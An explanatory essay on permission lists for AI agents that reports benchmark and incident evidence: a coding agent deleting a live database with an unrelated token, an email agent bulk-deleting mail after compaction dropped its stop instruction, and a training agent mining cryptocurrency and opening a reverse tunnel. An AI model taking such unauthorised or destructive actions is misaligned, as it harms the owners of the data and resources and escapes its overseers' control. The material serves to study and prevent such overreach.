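|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests.)

Without a signal, the agents could have detected only 14 of the 36 changes using their ordinary tools. Even in those 14 cases, the four models other than Fable each completed between 8 and 13 tasks with an unauthorised change. Notices helped the three strongest models most, but a notice cannot help if the approval ends after the agent has sent its request.

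In another test, agents fixed bugs in a program and published the result. After permission to publish was withdrawn, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published in all 12 runs without the final check but in none of the 12 with it. In 11 of the runs with the check, the agent then published to a separate test site, as its instructions allowed. In separate timing tests, the process took about 50 milliseconds, and Santos-Grueiro's software took less than a millisecond longer on average than a more direct program that made the same final check.

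The check can be too strict. In another test, each approval depended on an entire record, so the check refused an action if any field had changed, even one the agent had not read. The check also cannot protect against facts that its policy omits or routes that bypass it. If the calendar provider used the check, the agent could not publish the calendar without an approval that covered visibility, even though nobody had foreseen the change. The final check therefore works as a closed list, and someone still has to decide which approvals to give.

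### Effects that nobody can restore

If the agent emails the client's prices to a rival, the consultant can restore the mailbox, but the rival still has the prices. If it persuades the client to drop another supplier, restoring a backup won't bring back the client's earlier opinion. Making the calendar private again keeps out new visitors, but some people who saw the names will remember them. Caps give little protection because one reader may be enough to cause the harm. Only measures that work beforehand can help, such as a closed list, a delay during which someone reads the message, or a final check.

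The consultant can therefore reasonably default to an open list when the agent works on a copy of the trip folder in a sandbox with no network access, because the consultant can discard anything it does there. A closed list is a better default for any action that sends or publishes something, spends money, or changes who has access. The software should classify actions by who can see or use the result, rather than by whose account the agent is working in. Otherwise it could treat publishing the calendar as a harmless change to the consultant's own settings.

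## What incidents and tests show the lists leave out

Any list will have missing entries, no matter how long the consultant thinks about it. Incident reports can show what was missing when an agent caused trouble, and tests can show what agents do when their instructions don't cover something.

### A token meant for web domains

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. About 30 hours later, the founder, Crane, published a timeline in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its side in Abdelwahab's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

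The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. When a login credential did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, the storage that holds a database. It looked for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent a deletion request directly to Railway's programming interface. The live data was gone nine seconds later. According to Crane, the backups were also lost because Railway kept them in the same volume.

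PocketOS had created that token only to add and remove web domains. Crane says that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that nothing warned him how much this token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, for a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious. Even as Railway describes them, the narrower tokens mainly limit where someone can act, not what they can do there. A token for changing the live site's domains might therefore still have been able to delete that site's data.

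The agent also had a written rule against running destructive git commands unless the user had requested them. Deleting a volume is not a git command, so the rule covered only one way of losing data. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed and had broken its rules, but a model's later account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what led to it. Whatever the cause, the list needs changing, because it had no entry for using a credential that the principal had not supplied for the task.

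Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion requested through its programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface and also delays the deletion of backups. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway recovered the data. By then, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers had spent a Saturday dealing with drivers whose bookings they could not see.

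### An instruction that disappeared

The email deletion that Yan cites happened to Summer Yue, a director of safety research at Meta according to Fortune (2026). In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The same routine had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent began deleting emails in bulk. She sent three messages between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer it was using.

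Yue blamed *compaction*. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The summary apparently left out her instruction. She was not certain of the whole explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, and thought she might have missed something.

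An experiment modelled on the incident makes her explanation plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a similar inbox and told it not to act until the user said so. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, when it was prompted to continue but not authorised to delete anything, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so losing the instruction was not the only problem.

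In a wider set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average, and a smaller share in longer sessions. When separate software extracted the instructions and attached them to the summary, more than 90% remained.

Yue's list included deletion, and she had chosen "ask" for it. But her rule existed only as a sentence in a conversation, and the agent's mailbox access allowed deletion. If the mail software had held every deletion until she approved it, the contents of the summary would not have mattered.

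She also lacked a reliable way to stop the agent. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 of OpenClaw (2026) list new stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", which match messages she sent. The notes do not mention her, so the connection is an inference. They do not list her other message, "Stop don't do anything", and a phrase must still stand alone to work. A button that cuts off the agent's access would not depend on how someone words a message in a panic.

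### Computing power as a resource

The ROME model shows a different kind of gap. *Let It Flow* (2025), the researchers' own account, reports that they were training an agent to use tools when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and signs of cryptocurrency mining. This supports the part about mining in the Axios (2026) headline, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

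The researchers first suspected an intruder or a wrong setting. But the traffic recurred, and its timing matched episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. They found in the logs that the agent had started these actions itself, without being instructed to in any task. It had mined cryptocurrency on processors meant for training. It had also opened a *reverse tunnel*, an outgoing connection that lets an outside computer reach back in.

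The agent needed permission to run code, and nobody had limited what it could use the computing power for. Computing power is easy to leave off a list because it seems like background, but it costs money and someone else can profit from it. The tunnel would also have got past a rule against incoming connections, because the agent opened it from inside. A rule limiting outgoing connections to approved hosts would have blocked it.

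Axios reports that the researchers tightened the restrictions and created training data about staying within boundaries. The agent was still learning by trial and error at the time, so its behavior is poor evidence of how often a finished product would do the same. Agents also behaved unexpectedly in tests in July 2026. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests acted against outsiders.

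### Overreach that harms nobody

People report incidents when something goes badly wrong. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, also studied overreach that does no direct damage. Their test, AuthorizationBench, is based on 44 real cases from news reports, online forums, legal documents and research. For each case, they recorded the principal's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions the instruction did not authorise. In one case, a programmer lets an agent consult a forum about an error, and the agent posts a reply from the programmer's account.

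They turned the cases into working tasks, then created variants with different settings, stakes and pressure on the agent, for 286 tasks in all. Software did not block the unauthorised actions, but agents could finish every task without them. A simulated principal answered the agent's questions. Four models attempted every task once at each combination of two reasoning-effort levels and three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

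Agents overreached in 19.2% of the runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Overreach was about as common in runs where the agent completed the task, at 19.1%. The researchers counted only actions they had specified in advance, so the agents may have overreached in other ways too.

In 91 pairs of tasks, the unauthorised action was the same, but in one version it caused direct harm, such as a privacy breach or a financial loss. Agents overreached in 17.9% of runs with direct harm and 20.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. (One of the four models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did overreach significantly less often when harm would follow.)

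A list built only on harm would leave out the harmless version of each pair. Tasks without direct harm produced 36.6% of all the overreach, but that share mainly reflects how many such tasks the researchers included (101 of 286), so it isn't an estimate for ordinary use. The similar rates matter more, because if higher stakes do little to restrain an agent, one that deletes ten advertisements without asking may well treat the client's emails the same way. The consultant would miss this harmless warning by ignoring the advertisements.

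The harm an action will do is also hard to judge in advance. It is often easier to check whether the consultant authorised it.

Imagining attacks would also not be enough to find every entry the lists need. In 87 pairs, agents overreached in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, such as an approved procedure with tedious extra steps, and in 17.6% of runs when someone had planted malicious text.

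Agents that consulted the principal before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The link remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, framework, effort and type of task, but asking may not have caused the restraint, since agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to see. The simulated principal was also instructed to refuse every unauthorised action the agent proposed, and Yan's study showed that real people are less dependable.

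### Tests that tempt agents

Programmers often give coding agents brief requests without saying what is off limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle such requests, using 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs across four products and six models. In one scenario, the agent is asked to tidy a folder that contains two junk files and the only copy of some live passwords. In the paper's illustration, three of the four products deleted the passwords.

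They also wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except for a statement of what the user had authorised. Claude Code, running a model called GLM-4.6, overreached in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. In a larger set of scenarios that varied other features at random, the effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points. Writing the scope into a request therefore seems to help, but perhaps not by much on average. A test that always includes such a statement can make an agent look safer than it is, because it doesn't measure what the agent does in cases the list doesn't cover.

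The software around the model mattered even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, and 27.7% in Claude Code. The test ran without permission checks such as auto mode, so the 27.7% figure does not describe Claude Code with its usual protection. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those flagged automatically were false alarms, all from one type of scenario.

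*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Authorization Drift Benchmark, in which each of the 648 tasks offers the agent a shortcut. For example, an agent might have to draft a follow-up email using the contact details it already has. Searching a manager's mailbox would improve the draft, but the task doesn't authorise it. Tool outputs contain hints that make such a step look natural, but they don't tell the agent to take it.

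Overreach was common across 13 models and 25,207 runs. The models that completed at least 90% of the tasks overreached in 43% to 61% of their runs. Llama 4 Maverick did so in only 2.9%, but it completed just 27% of the tasks, so its rate may be low because it did very little. For 86% of the tasks that Cao and colleagues analysed, at least one run succeeded without overreach, which suggests that overreach was usually unnecessary. But people who checked 20 tasks judged the authorised path workable in only 70% of them.

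The benchmark points to a likely gap in the consultant's list. The most common form of overreach was collecting more data than the task allowed, and a consultant who allows all reading as harmless would not see it.

### Why these are not rates for ordinary use

An agent that overreaches in half of such tests may do so in a smaller share of ordinary tasks, because every task in the benchmark deliberately offers a tempting shortcut. If a share *o* of ordinary tasks offers such a shortcut, and the agent takes a share *t* of those it meets, it overreaches in this way in *o* × *t* of all tasks. In the benchmark, *o* is 1. If the real share were 2%, an invented figure, an agent that took half of the shortcuts would overreach in 1% of its tasks.

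The way Cao and colleagues chose their tasks also raises *t*. Two trial models each attempted every candidate task four times, and a task passed only if at least two of the eight attempts took the shortcut. Suppose models take the shortcut 5% of the time on half of the candidates and 50% of the time on the other half, for an average of 27.5%. A task in the first half has about a 6% chance of passing, and one in the second half about 96%. Among the tasks that pass, the average rises to about 47%, even though the models are the same. Cao and colleagues also revised failed tasks and tried them again. They call the result a stress test and say it does not measure how common overreach is in normal use.

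*SNARE* (2026), which adapts its scenarios to draw out overreach, found it in 19.51% of harmless requests. The AuthorizationBench figure is almost the same, probably by coincidence, because the two tests chose their tasks differently. Such tests are more useful for comparing two agents on the same tasks and finding actions that the list does not mention.

### What collections of incidents contain

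Collections of real incidents avoid artificial temptation, but they have their own selection problem. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and press reports. They found 602 candidates and merged duplicates to get 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. Only 92 were failures with no attacker involved. The rest include many weaknesses that researchers demonstrated without harming anyone.

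Of the 92 failures, 87 had real consequences. Agents surely have more near misses than that implies, but people seldom publish them. A list based on these records would therefore miss the same dangers as a list based only on actual harm. Kumar and colleagues also warn against calculating failure rates from the registry, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, searched two general databases of AI incidents and kept 695 cases in which a failure arose between an agent and the people it dealt with. They then checked a random sample of 280 records that the search had passed over and found 23 more cases. At that rate, the search missed about 230 cases, or roughly a quarter of the total. They also found that reports rarely give consistent details of what an agent needed approval for or how far its access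 reached, which is what someone revising a permission list most needs to know.

Reports can also be slow to arrive. The AI Incident Database's entry on Yue's inbox, *Incident 1542* (2026), is dated 18 June, nearly four months after the event. It says the agent "attempted to delete" her emails, which is more cautious than her own description.

Some collections of incidents come from companies that benefit if the problem looks large. Cyera, for example, sells data security products, including one for agents. Its *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The individual cases can still suggest entries for a list, even if the total is unreliable.

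### How likely the next incident is to be new

A collection can also help to estimate how much the list still leaves out. Suppose someone sorts *N* incidents into kinds, and *k* of the kinds have occurred exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind at about

*k* / *N*.

This is because an incident whose kind occurred only once in the collection would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. There are *k* such incidents among the *N*, so their share is *k*/*N*.

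Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that an incident is of kind *i*. The expected chance that the next incident is of a new kind is Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ᴺ, and the expected value of *k*/*N* is Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. The sums differ only by a factor of 1 − *p*ᵢ in each term, which is close to 1 for rare kinds.

Suppose a firm has recorded 120 incidents, including 18 kinds that have occurred only once (these numbers are invented). The chance that the next incident is of a kind not yet on the list is about 18/120, or 15%. The chance of at least one such incident in the next ten is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. The firm should therefore expect its list to fail again soon, and needs a good default rule. The 15% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 18 kinds, and the true figure could easily be 10% or 20%.

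The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a kind of incident. Wang, Zhu and colleagues sorted their 695 incidents into 12 broad kinds, and the 23 cases they had missed all fit those kinds. Even if 11 of the 12 kinds had occurred only once, the estimate would be below 2%. Describing every incident in enough detail to make it unique would raise the estimate to 100%. For a permission list, two incidents should count as the same kind if the same rule would have prevented both. Yue's inbox and the PocketOS database are both cases of unwanted deletion, but a rule about stray credentials would have helped only PocketOS.

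The estimate also assumes that incidents are independent and that future ones will come from the same mix as past ones. That mix would hold only if agents, their tools and the jobs people give them stayed the same, and they have not done so for even a few months at a time. An agent that gains a new ability, such as making phone calls, can cause incidents that nobody could have predicted from earlier counts. Duplicate reports also distort the estimate, since a kind of incident that occurred once can seem to have occurred twice.

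The assumption fails even when a list works. Suppose 85 of every 100 incidents are of known kinds and 15 are of new kinds. If better rules prevent half of the known ones, about 57 incidents remain and the share of new kinds rises to 26%, although the agent has become safer. The estimate applies to the next reported incident, not the next action, and does not measure how bad that incident will be.

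### Revising the list

The incidents and the forum case suggest these changes to the Lisbon agent's list:

| Case | New entry or scope |
|---|---|
| PocketOS | Never use a password or token that the consultant did not provide for this task |
| Yue's inbox | Ask before deleting any email, with the mail software enforcing the rule |
| ROME | Use computing power only for the trip, up to a fixed cost, and never open a connection that lets others in |
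| Forum reply in AuthorizationBench | Reading a site never includes posting on it |

The consultant can handle later incidents in much the same way. In a company, one named person should be responsible for the list.

1. **Collect reports from everyone affected.** The client or an airline may notice something before the consultant does, just as a cloud provider's firewall noticed ROME. The software should also report every action that fell under the default rule. People should report harmless overreach too, and should not rely on the agent to report itself. OpenAI's Operator, for example, gave the wrong total for the eggs it bought.
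2. **Save the evidence.** This includes the instruction, the permissions in force, the calls, the route and the version of each tool. Anything nobody knows should be marked as unknown.
3. **Find the fault.** The list may have had no entry for the effect, or the scope may have been too wide. If a suitable rule existed but nothing enforced it, as in Yue's case, a new entry will not help.
4. **Write the change in terms of the effect.** The consultant should then look for every route to it again.
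5. **Test it.** The new rule should stop a replay of the incident in a sandbox. Running it on a few weeks of ordinary actions will show how many useful ones it would have blocked or interrupted.
6. **Tell others.** The tool's maker may be able to fix the problem for everyone, and a public database can warn people who use different tools.

The new rule also has to apply to permissions the consultant has already granted. Railway's change applied to existing tokens, so even an old script that deletes a volume now gets the 48-hour delay, whereas Android's local network permission exempted older apps at first. If a service offers a change like Railway's, it is the better choice, because nobody has to find every old permission.

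Otherwise, the consultant should search for every permission that the new rule would have changed, including those of sub-agents and scheduled jobs. Any that could cause an irreversible loss should end at once, even if that breaks a routine. The others can run until a fixed date, perhaps a week away, to give the consultant time to replace them. Approvals waiting in a queue should lapse. Changing the agent's settings does not cancel a token saved in a file, so the consultant also has to revoke it with the service that issued it.
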